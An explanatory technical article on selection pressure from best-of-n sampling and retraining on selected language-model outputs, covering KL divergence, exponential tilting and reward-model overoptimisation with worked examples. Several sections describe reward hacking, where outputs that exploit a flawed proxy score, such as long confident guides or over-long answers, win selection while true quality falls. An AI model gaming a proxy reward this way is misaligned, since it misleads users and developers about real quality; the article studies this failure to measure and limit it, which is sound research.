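# Selection pressure from picking the best model outputs and from retraining on them

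## What is being selected, and what does selection pressure mean here?

A language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to a prompt. It can produce many different replies to the same prompt, some better than others. Anyone who can tell which are better can get better results without changing the program, by generating several replies, scoring them and keeping the best. Developers often also train the model on the replies they kept, which makes it generate such replies more often, and then repeat the cycle. Both practices are forms of selection, and the same equation describes them and natural selection in biology, although the resemblance is only partial.

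### The model as a distribution

Language models build text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and everything generated so far (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the reply ends. The probability of a complete reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a reply has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the model produces it 18% of the time.

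An output is one complete reply. For a fixed prompt, a model gives each possible output a probability, and sampling means drawing an output according to those probabilities. The draw has to be random because selection needs outputs that differ. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so ten samples would be ten copies of the same text. Lambert reports that values between 0.7 and 1.0 are common when developers sample in order to select. The reference model is the model before any selection.

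### Proxy score and true quality

For some mathematics and coding tasks, a program can check whether an output is correct. For most prompts no such check exists, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a reward model as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, with better responses to the same prompt getting higher numbers. Real reward models only approximate this ranking.

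The reason lies in how developers make them. Human judges look at two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then take a language model, add a small layer that returns a single number, and adjust the whole until the numbers reproduce the judges' choices as well as possible. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which the probability that a judge prefers output i to output j is

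P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)),

where r_i and r_j are the two scores. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, a lead of two points to 88%. Only differences count: adding 100 to every score changes nothing.

So the score is a learned summary of a limited set of human comparisons. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) distinguish the proxy reward, which a computer can calculate, from the true reward, which is the often hidden quality that users care about. They regard every proxy as imperfect, partly because good human labels are scarce and partly because aims such as helpfulness or safety are hard to reduce to a number. Lambert's examples of the gap include long, confident replies that score well without being more useful, and strings of rare tokens that raise the score because of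 quirks in the reward model's training.

### Five answers to one prompt

Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" and the reference model can give only five answers.

| Answer | Content | Probability | Proxy score | True quality (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Wash it." | 0.40 | 1 | 2 |
| B | Rinse in cold water, then wash | 0.30 | 2 | 4 |
| C | Blot, rinse in cold water, wash with detergent | 0.15 | 3 | 6 |
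| D | As C, with a soak first and a warning not to dry the shirt until the stain has gone | 0.10 | 4 | 8 |
| E | A long, well-formatted guide that begins by ironing the stain dry, which sets it | 0.05 | 5 | 1 |

From A to D, the reward model's score rises with true quality. The model fails on E, the rarest and worst answer, by giving it the highest score. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, the average proxy score is 2.10 and the average true quality is 3.75.

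Best-of-n, the simplest selection rule, draws n outputs independently from the reference model, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score. This changes only the distribution of outputs that reach the user. Lambert stresses that the model itself stays the same, and he notes that companies use related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each query.

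With n = 2, answer A has the lowest score, so it is selected only when both draws are A, which has probability 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. Answer E is selected whenever at least one draw is E. The probability that neither draw is E is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so E is selected with probability 0.0975. For D to be selected, both draws must be D or a lower-scoring answer (0.95² = 0.9025), but not both below D (0.85² = 0.7225), so its probability is 0.9025 − 0.7225 = 0.18. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove that the same subtraction works for every n and any finite set of outputs with no tied scores. An output is selected with probability F^n − G^n, where F is the reference model's probability of drawing an output that scores no higher than this one, and G is its probability of drawing one that scores strictly lower.

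| Answer | Before | After best-of-2 | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.3300 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.2325 | 1.55 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.1800 | 1.80 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.0975 | 1.95 |

Answer A's share falls by 24 percentage points, and the shares of the other four answers rise by the same total. The average proxy score rises from 2.10 to about 2.73, and the average true quality from 3.75 to about 4.57. The user is therefore better off on average, even though the worst answer's share has almost doubled.

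### Selection pressure as reweighting

The last column of the table is the heart of the matter. Any selection rule that acts on the outputs of a model can be written as

p′(x) = p(x) · w(x),

where p(x) is the probability of output x before selection, p′(x) its probability afterwards, and w(x) the factor by which selection multiplies it. The factors average to 1 when each counts in proportion to p(x), since probability that one output gains must come from another. Selection pressure is the extent to which the factors differ from 1. If someone drew two answers and kept one by tossing a coin, every factor would be exactly 1 and there would be no pressure at all, however many answers went in the bin.

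Selection multiplies each output's probability by a factor w(x), so an output that the model never generates stays at zero. The model's support, the set of outputs with non-zero probability, can therefore shrink under selection but cannot grow. Under best-of-n, w(x) can never exceed n, because the chance that an output turns up at all in n draws is at most n times its probability. An answer with a probability of one in a million reaches at most two in a million under best-of-2, whatever its score. Best-of-n also depends only on the order of the scores, so the table would be the same if E had a score of 500 instead of 5.

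*Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (Frank, 2012) gives the biological form of the equation. If type i in a population has frequency q_i and leaves w_i offspring, its frequency after selection is q_i multiplied by w_i and divided by the average number of offspring. The factor w(x) for outputs is therefore what biologists call relative fitness. Frank also derives that selection changes the average of any trait by the covariance between that trait and relative fitness, and the same holds for outputs.

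If the trait is true quality, its covariance with w in the wine example is 0.82, which is exactly the improvement from 3.75 to 4.57. Selecting on a proxy helps to the extent that outputs with high factors also have high quality, with each output weighted by how often the model produces it. At n = 2, answers C and D contribute most of the gain, and E is still too rare to undo it. With enough samples, E dominates the selected outputs, and true quality falls while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

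### KL divergence

Five factors are easy to read, but a real model has astronomically many outputs, and comparing selection rules calls for a single number. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the new distribution from the old:

D(p′ ‖ p) = Σ p′(x) · ln( p′(x) / p(x) ).

The ratio inside the logarithm is w(x), so the KL divergence is the average of ln w(x) over the selected outputs, measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

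Beirami and colleagues use a case with two outputs that is small enough to work by hand. The reference model produces 0 and 1 with probability one half each, and 1 has the higher score. Best-of-2 returns 0 only when both draws are 0, so the new probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75, and the factors are 0.5 and 1.5. Then

D = 0.25 · ln 0.5 + 0.75 · ln 1.5 = −0.173 + 0.304 = 0.131 nats.

With best-of-3, the probability of 0 falls to one eighth and the divergence rises to 0.316 nats. Practitioners often call the divergence "KL distance", but Lambert points out that it is not a true distance. One reason is that its value depends on the direction of measurement. Measured from the new distribution back to the old, the best-of-2 divergence is 0.144 nats instead of 0.131.

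For the five wine answers, best-of-2 gives a divergence of 0.158 nats, below the maximum of 0.193 that a general formula allows for two samples. The divergence measures how far probability has moved, not whether the move was an improvement. If the reward model's scores in the two-output case were reversed, best-of-2 would favour the worse output and the divergence would still be 0.131 nats. Beirami and colleagues treat a small divergence as desirable because a model that stays close to its reference largely keeps its original abilities.

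### From selecting to retraining

Unlike best-of-n, which starts afresh with each query, rejection-sampling fine-tuning changes the model itself. As Lambert describes it, developers choose a set of prompts, sample several outputs for each (10 to 30 or more in successful implementations), score them with a reward model, and train the starting model further on the top ones. He lists Meta's Llama 2 chat models and OpenAI's WebGPT, an early system that answered questions by searching the web, among the projects that used the method, and adds that its details remain poorly documented.

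The "top" outputs can be the best for each prompt or the best overall. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four outputs for each. Keeping the best output for each prompt yields one training example per prompt. Keeping the five best outputs overall yields two examples for one prompt and none for another, whose best output scores only 0.6 and is beaten by outputs for other prompts. The second rule selects among prompts as well as outputs, so the model isn't trained on the prompts where its scores are lowest.

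People can do the selecting without meaning to train anything. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, start from the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures per request. Users enlarge the one they like, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, so a later model trained on that dataset learns from the winners. The researchers describe such choices with a softer rule than best-of-n. A user looks at K items and picks each with a probability proportional to e raised to its score, which lets weaker items win sometimes. If the next model reproduces the chosen items perfectly, its distribution is

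p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · H(x),

where t counts the rounds and H(x) always lies between 0 and K. This is the reweighting formula again, with H in the place of w. Applied to the wine answers with K = 2, the softer rule multiplies E by 1.82 (best-of-2 gave 1.95) and A by 0.61 (instead of 0.40), so the pressure points the same way and is weaker.

Retraining carries the effect of selection into the next round. If the model learns to copy the best-of-2 outputs perfectly, its own probability of giving answer E rises from 0.05 to 0.0975, and the next round starts from there. Real copying is imperfect because a training set is a finite sample. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that repeatedly reusing finite samples removes rare forms even when nobody prefers one form to another. Riis calls this effect drift and analyses it separately from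 selection. Answer E, with a probability of only 0.05, could disappear from a small training set by chance despite its high score.

The formula leaves three questions open. The first is how strong the pressure is, including how fast the factors grow with the number of samples and when an imperfect score makes further selection harmful. The second is how the pressure accumulates when each round starts from the result of the last and drift also acts. The third is whether the selected outputs resemble evolving organisms in anything beyond the algebra. In Frank's simplest case, each type is a clone, and w_i counts the copies it makes of itself. Answer E makes no copies of itself. A sorting step kept it because a reward model gave it a high score, whereas a replicator becomes numerous through copying that depends on its own features.

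## How far does choosing the best of n samples shift the outputs?

With five possible answers, the rule F^n − G^n gives the probability of each one after selection. A real model has too many possible replies to list, but the calculation stays short because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so an output's rank determines how selection changes its probability.

### The distribution of the winner

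An output's quantile, u, is the probability that the reference model produces an output scoring no higher. This is the same quantity as F in the earlier rule. An output with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the model generates. If each possible output is improbable, the quantile of an output drawn at random from the model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

The best of n draws lies at or below quantile u only if all n draws do. Each does so with probability u, so the chance for all of them is u^n. Differentiating this, as *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) does, gives the density of the winner's quantile:

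n · u^(n−1).

The density was 1 everywhere before selection, so this expression is also the factor w by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at quantile u. This factor rises from 0 at the bottom of the ranking to the limit of n at the top.

The factor is below 1 for most outputs. Under best-of-16, it is about 0.0005 for an output in the middle of the ranking (u = 0.5) and 3.3 for one at u = 0.9, and only outputs above u = 0.83 become more likely. Under best-of-64, that threshold rises to 0.94, so selection makes about 94% of the model's usual output less likely.

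The selected output's average quantile is n/(n+1), which is 0.67 for two samples, 0.80 for four and 0.985 for 64. This is also the win rate, the probability that the selected output outscores a fresh output from the reference model. Beirami and colleagues explain this by considering n + 1 outputs, with n available for selection and one set aside as the reference model's output. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the best is among the n available for selection with probability n/(n+1). They also prove that the win rate never exceeds this value when the model has a finite number of outputs and a tie counts as half a win.

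### A formula for the divergence

The KL divergence is the average of ln w over the selected outputs. Here ln w equals ln n + (n−1) · ln u, and the average of ln u over the selected outputs is −1/n. Therefore

D = ln n − (n−1)/n.

| n | Average quantile of the winner | KL formula (nats) | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
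| 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.17 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 5.91 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 0.99998 | 10.00 | 4.27 |

When n is large, the formula is close to ln n − 1, so each doubling of the number of samples adds about 0.69 nats while doubling the compute used for sampling. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples, and reaching 20 would take about 1.3 billion.

The last column of the table assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution. The expected best score is the average of the scores at each quantile u, weighted by n · u^(n−1). Each quadrupling of the sample count adds less than the one before. Going from 4 samples to 16 raises the expected best score by 0.74 standard deviations, and going from 16 to 64 raises it by 0.58. Going from 64 to 1,024 brings it to 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 0.45 per quadrupling.

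The upper tail of the score distribution determines how fast the returns diminish. If scores have a hard maximum, the gains stop there. If scores follow an exponential distribution, whose tail is much thicker than the bell curve's, the expected best of 64 is 3.74 standard deviations above the mean and the expected best of 1,024 is 6.51 above. Each doubling of n adds about 0.69 standard deviations. The divergence is the same in each case because it depends only on how the samples rank.

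### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Several papers had used ln n − (n−1)/n as the exact divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues prove that for a model with a finite number of outputs, this formula is an upper bound and the true divergence can be much lower.

The outputs can be laid along a line from 0 to 1 in order of score, each taking up a stretch as long as its probability. The formula treats every point on the line as a separate output with its own factor, w, which keeps rising within a stretch. A real output has only one factor, the average over its stretch. The KL divergence is the average of w · ln w along the line. Because w · ln w curves upwards as w grows, replacing varying values of w with their average can only lower the result. The reduction is large for long stretches but almost zero for short ones.

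For a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n overestimates how far choosing the best of n samples shifts the outputs. With four samples, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, but the true value is 0.46. With a thousand, it gives 5.91 nats, but the true value never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, which it approaches as the better output becomes almost certain to be chosen.

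Tied scores have the same effect as a short list of outputs. Suppose a checker only passes or fails each output, half of the model's outputs pass, and the selector breaks ties at random. Selection then multiplies the probability of every passing output by one factor and that of every failing output by another, so the divergence equals that of the two-output model even if millions of different outputs pass. Beirami and colleagues assume no ties, but *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work by Youssef Mroueh, one of its co-authors, derives similar bounds without that assumption.

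The formula is accurate when repeats among the samples are unlikely. Beirami and colleagues show that it differs from the true divergence by at most 2n(n−1) times the sum of the squared output probabilities. If no output has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. At n = 1,000 the bound is about 2 nats, which is too loose to be useful, but long open-ended replies usually have probabilities far below one in a million. The formula is less accurate for short factual questions, where repeats are more likely. With Google's Gemma 9B model and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it was well above the true divergence at about 20 samples. Researchers often plot the score gained against the formula's value, so their graphs make best-of-n appear to shift the outputs slightly more than it does.

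### Exponential tilting

A developer might instead ask which distribution has the highest average score for a given divergence from the reference model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chat models on human preferences, pursues this aim by maximising

average score − (1/β) · D(q ‖ p)

over all distributions q, where p is the reference model and β sets how much the score counts against the divergence. The solution is

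p*(x) = p(x) · e^(β·r(x)) / Z,

where r(x) is the score and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is exponential tilting. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, derive it by rearranging the objective. Apart from a constant, the objective equals −1/β times the divergence of q from p*. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the best q is p* itself.

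The five answers about the wine stain show how tilting differs from best-of-n. A tilt with β = 0.425 has the same divergence as best-of-2, 0.158 nats.

| Answer | Proxy score | Factor under best-of-2 | Factor under the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| B | 2 | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| C | 3 | 1.55 | 1.27 |
| D | 4 | 1.80 | 1.94 |
| E | 5 | 1.95 | 2.97 |

The tilt has an average proxy score of 2.81, against 2.73 for best-of-2, and its score must be at least as high if it is the optimum. It gains largely by tripling the share of answer E, the guide that sets the stain. Its average true quality is 4.28, against 4.57 for best-of-2, so a method that does better on the proxy can be worse for the user.

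Unlike best-of-n, tilting depends on the size of the scores, so if E scored 500, it would get almost all the probability. Tilting can also multiply an output's probability by more than n, which is the limit under best-of-n.

### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) place tilting and best-of-n in one family. Both methods multiply each output's reference probability by a non-decreasing function of its score, then renormalise. The function is an exponential for tilting and a power of the score's quantile for best-of-n.

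Gui and colleagues then ask which member of the family has the highest win rate against the reference model at a given KL divergence. The optimum is an exponential tilt of the quantile u instead of the raw score. At the same KL divergence as best-of-2, it wins 67.6% of comparisons, while best-of-2 wins 66.7%. This gap of 0.9 percentage points shrinks as n grows, so they call best-of-n "essentially optimal".

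That verdict depends on using win rate as the goal. Win rate counts a narrow victory the same as a huge one, which suits scores learned from pairwise comparisons, because the order of those scores is more reliable than the distances between them. Gui and colleagues note that win rate is the wrong measure if scores have an absolute scale.

Best-of-n can fall well short of the highest average score possible at the same divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses a model with three outputs, whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and whose scores are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 produces an average score of 0.24, while a tilt with the same divergence, 0.42 nats, produces 0.32. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so it raises the middle output's share from 20% to 50% even though that output scores only slightly better than the worst. The tilt leaves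 the middle output's share almost unchanged and moves probability from the worst output to the top one. Best-of-n comes close to the optimal curve only at about 50 samples, when the top output is nearly always among them.

Normally distributed scores are a milder case. Tilting them by β moves the bell curve up by β standard deviations and produces a divergence of β²/2 nats, so the largest possible gain for a divergence D is √(2D) standard deviations. At the divergence of best-of-64, the largest possible gain is 2.52 standard deviations, and best-of-64 achieves 2.34. Between n = 2 and n = 1,000, best-of-n achieves 91% to 94% of the possible gain.

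The two methods can also coincide exactly. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares the factor n · u^(n−1) with that of the tilted distribution. Since u^(n−1) equals e^((n−1)·ln u), best-of-n is an exponential tilt with ln u in place of the score and n − 1 in place of β. It equals the ordinary tilt when the score is a linear function of ln u. For other scores, *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that best-of-n with a finite n does not necessarily approximate the tilted distribution, although earlier work linked the two under simplifying assumptions.

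Instead of fixing n, a developer can keep drawing until an output reaches a set score. Beirami and colleagues show that if a fraction a of outputs reaches that score, the divergence is ln(1/a) and the win rate is 1 − a/2. With a = 1/4, this rule needs four draws on average and its outputs win 87.5% of comparisons, against 80% for best-of-4, but its divergence is 1.39 nats instead of 0.64. At a divergence of 0.64 nats, its win rate would be only about 74%. Which rule is better depends on whether it matters more to limit computation or to stay close to the reference model.

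### Approximating the tilt with samples

Exact tilting is infeasible for a language model. Khalaf and colleagues explain that drawing even one token from the tilted distribution would require summing over every possible continuation of the text, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Developers can, however, sample from the reference model and score the outputs, and some rules closely approximate the tilt using only these two steps.

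Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks output i with probability proportional to e^(β·r_i), where r_i is the output's reward. At β = 0, each of the n outputs is equally likely to be picked, so the result has the same distribution as the reference model. As β grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. If β stays fixed while n grows, the distribution approaches the exponential tilt of the reference model. Ferbach and colleagues used this rule with β = 1 to model people choosing among K pictures.

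*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* measures how fast. For scores between 0 and 1, the divergence of the tilted distribution from soft best-of-n is at most

sinh²(β/2) / n,

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially. Doubling the samples halves the bound, and the paper proves that no rate faster than 1/n holds in general. With β = 3 and 100 samples the bound is 0.045 nats, which is a close match. With β = 10 the same guarantee takes about 121,000 samples. Gentle tilts are therefore cheap to imitate and steep ones are not. The approximation also errs on the cautious side: *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) shows that soft best-of-n with finite n always stays closer to the reference model than the full tilt does.

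A related rule in *ExpBoN* (2026) adds random noise from an exponential distribution to each score and keeps the output with the highest total. This multiplies an output's probability by at most n, and also by at most e raised to the power of the score range divided by the noise scale. If the range is three times the noise scale, the factor can't exceed about 20 however many samples the developer draws, whereas plain best-of-n has no such fixed limit.

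Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues propose, keeps the hard choice of the top score and randomises the number of samples. The software draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1 so that there is always at least one sample, and runs best-of-n with the result. Averaging n · u^(n−1) over the random n gives the factor

(μu + 1) · e^(μ(u−1)).

This is an exponential in u multiplied by a slowly rising term, so it resembles an exponential tilt of the quantile. Sometimes the software draws only one output and must return it, so even the lowest-scoring outputs keep a factor of e^(−μ). Under best-of-n with two or more samples, that factor would be zero.

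Khalaf and colleagues compared Best-of-Poisson with the exponential tilt that has the same average score. The difference in KL divergence from the reference model was on the order of 10⁻³ nats and never above 7 × 10⁻³. The result assumes that scores are uniformly distributed, so an output's score equals its quantile. They consider this assumption mild because a developer can convert any set of scores to ranks, but the conversion discards the distances between scores. With the three-output model above, Best-of-Poisson would be close to optimal for the ranks but could be far from optimal for the scores themselves.

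### Training a model to reproduce best-of-n

All these rules need several samples for every query. Gui and colleagues propose drawing the extra samples only during training, to produce a model whose single outputs follow the best-of-n distribution. Their method, BoNBoN, uses the best and the worst of each set of n samples. One part of the training imitates the best outputs. The other part pushes the model to raise the log-probability of the best sample relative to the worst by as much as best-of-n does on average. They derive this average increase as (n−1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)), which is about 18 nats for n = 8.

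They tested the method on Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, with dialogue and summarisation tasks. Imitating the best outputs alone brought only marginal improvement. Training on the gap alone let the model make both outputs less likely, as long as the worse one's probability fell further, and the lost probability tended to go to very long replies. Combining the two avoided both problems. Standard methods of training on preference pairs reached comparable win rates only with larger side effects, in some cases nearly doubling the average length of replies.

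The experiments also show that large differences in reply length can barely affect the estimated KL divergence, so two models with the same divergence from the reference can behave very differently. Gui and colleagues measured win rates with an off-the-shelf reward model, which they treated as the truth. The win rates therefore show successful imitation of best-of-n, but not whether people would have preferred the replies.

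### Outputs too rare to sample

An output that appears in none of the n samples cannot win, whatever its score. If the model produces it with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

When the output has the highest score of all, this is also the probability that best-of-n returns it.

When p = 10⁻³, 64 samples have a 6% chance of containing the output, and a thousand have a 63% chance. An even chance takes 693 samples and a 99% chance takes about 4,600, which requires a lot of compute but is feasible. When p = 10⁻⁹, a thousand samples have a one-in-a-million chance of containing the output, 60,000 have a 0.006% chance, and an even chance would take 693 million. Best-of-n cannot find such an output in practice, even though the model assigns it a nonzero probability.

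The relevant p is often the total probability of a whole class of outputs. A reply of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so a model will almost certainly never produce that exact text twice. If someone wants a correct solution to a problem, p is the combined probability of all the replies that contain one, which may be one in ten or one in a billion.

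Rare outputs can also make the divergence grow unevenly with n. Beirami and colleagues construct a model with five outputs in which the top-scoring one has probability 10⁻⁴ and the other four share the rest equally. As n grows, the divergence soon levels off near 1.4 nats, because the selected output is almost always the best of the four common ones. It climbs again only when n approaches 10,000 and the rare output starts to appear, and it ends at 9.2 nats. Someone who stopped at a few hundred samples would see a flat curve and could easily conclude that the model had no better output.

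In theory, exponential tilting has no such threshold. It can make an output of probability 10⁻⁹ almost certain if the output's score is high enough, which corresponds to a KL divergence from the reference model of about ln(10⁹), or 20.7 nats. Any rule that picks one of n draws from the reference model, including soft best-of-n, can raise that probability to at most n in a billion. Only retraining between rounds can raise the output's probability in the model that produces the draws.

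## What happens to true quality when the score is imperfect?

The gains calculated so far are in the proxy score. How much true quality improves depends on the kind of error in the score. Some errors only reduce the improvement, while others make heavily selected outputs worse than unselected ones.

### Random noise in the score

In the simplest case, the proxy score equals true quality plus a random error that is independent of it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work this out for normal distributions. If an output's score is s points above average, its true quality is above average by an expected

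s · V_q / (V_q + V_e),

where V_q is the variance of true quality among the model's outputs and V_e is the variance of the error. When the two variances are equal, half of any lead in the score is real.

The best of 64 samples is expected to score 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The score's variance here is twice that of true quality, so this equals 2.34 × √2 = 3.31 standard deviations of true quality. On average, half of that is a gain in true quality, 1.66 standard deviations, and the other half is noise. Selecting by a perfect score would give a gain of 2.34 from the same 64 samples, and matching that with the noisy score takes roughly 1,300 samples.

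Taking the winning score at face value would overestimate the improvement by a factor of two. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

Normally distributed noise never makes further sampling harmful. The real share of the lead stays at one half for any n, and the expected best score rises with n, so expected true quality rises too. If the error variance were nine times that of quality, only a tenth of the lead would be real, and best-of-64 would still gain 0.74 standard deviations, though this is a small gain for 64 samples. If true quality falls as the score rises, the cause must be something other than this kind of noise.

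### Heavy-tailed error

The fixed split between quality and error depends on the normal distribution. A very high score can come from high quality, a large error or some of each, and most such scores come from whichever combination is most likely.

Suppose true quality is still normal with a standard deviation of 1, but the error follows an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation. Each extra point of error is then rarer by the same factor, while each extra point of quality is rarer by a larger factor than the one before. Above a certain score, further increases come almost entirely from larger errors, so the winner's expected quality levels off at one standard deviation above the mean as n grows.

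A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail thins out more slowly than any exponential. When the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score is far more likely to come from one huge error than from good quality. As n grows, the true quality of the picked output rises at first, then falls back towards the reference model's average. It can't fall below that average if the error is independent of quality, because a better output is always at least as likely to be picked as a worse one.

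Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a related result about KL divergence. When the error is heavy-tailed, some distributions have an average score as high as anyone likes and a divergence from the reference model as small as anyone likes, with no gain in true quality. A small example shows how. Suppose a fraction 1/t² of outputs score above t, purely through error. Those outputs score 2t on average. Now raise their total probability to 10/t and leave everything else in proportion:

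| Threshold t | Probability of the top outputs before | After | Gain in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | about 20 | 0.082 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | about 20 | 0.0013 |

The average score rises by 20 points in both rows, yet at least 99% of outputs still come from the old distribution, so average quality barely moves. A penalty on KL divergence can't prevent this, because the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 20 would require a divergence of 200 nats.

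Loosening the KL penalty keeps raising true quality if the error is independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that its tail thins faster than any exponential, as normal noise does. This happens because exponential tilting multiplies each probability by e^(β·(quality + error)), which splits into one factor for quality and one for error. Quality therefore rises exactly as much as it would at the same β under a perfect score, and the error only adds to the divergence.

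Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. Their result for heavy-tailed error shows that harmful distributions exist, but it doesn't show that training will produce them. Best-of-n would need a large n to reach the distributions in the table, because it multiplies no output's probability by more than n.

### Errors among the highest scores

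In the wine example, scores run only from 1 to 5, so the error has no heavy tail. True quality still falls because answer E, the guide that sets the stain, gets an inflated score.

| n | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 2.73 | 4.57 |
| 5 | 3.60 | 5.17 |
| 18 | 4.55 | 3.67 |
| 64 | 4.96 | 1.26 |

True quality peaks at five samples. From 18 samples on, the user would do better with a single unselected answer.

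Real reward models are prone to this pattern because developers train them on comparisons between typical outputs. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. Strong selection then favours answers longer than any in that data, even though the extra length has stopped improving them. They call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

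A score can also mislead within the training range. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may score long answers higher. Selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like noise in their data, with part of the gain in score not matched by a gain in quality.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracing the full curve takes far more human judgements than a laboratory can afford. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used this score to label the better output in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then selected outputs by proxy score and tracked the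 gold score.

The outputs came from GPT-3 models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations. In best-of-n, the average gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, it followed

R = d · (α − β·d),

where R is the gain over the reference model and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. (This β has nothing to do with the one in exponential tilting.)

The square root makes sense because, with normally distributed scores, the largest possible gain is proportional to √D. The α term therefore describes a steady gain from selection, reduced by noise. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to misleading scores outside the training range. Both constants improved with proxy size, roughly logarithmically.

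Under the formula, the gain in true quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and falls back to zero at twice that d, which is four times the divergence. If the gain peaked at 2 nats, or about 19 samples, it would be zero at 8 nats, or about 8,100 samples. Beyond that, the formula predicts outputs worse than the reference model's.

Many curves can fit data already collected, so the strongest evidence for this one is that it predicted new results. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats, and the formula extrapolated well. The proxy score was harder to predict.

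Several other findings bear on what a developer can do:

- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons didn't help, while one pass over 8,000 did.
- A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than one of 1.2 billion, having started from better outputs. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

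Results vary a lot between prompts, which the averages don't show. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer the proxy scored highest among 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 samples, it was a confused sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer. So the gold model also makes errors, and the experiment can't detect harm from the gap between the labels and what people want.

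### Why KL divergence does not compare methods fairly

Gao and colleagues also optimised against the same proxies with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to raise its average score. The gold score again rose and then fell, but the formula that fit best was R = d · (α − β·ln d). They note that this formula can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to bring true quality to its peak and to push it past that peak. Under best-of-n, the divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each training step starts from the model the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

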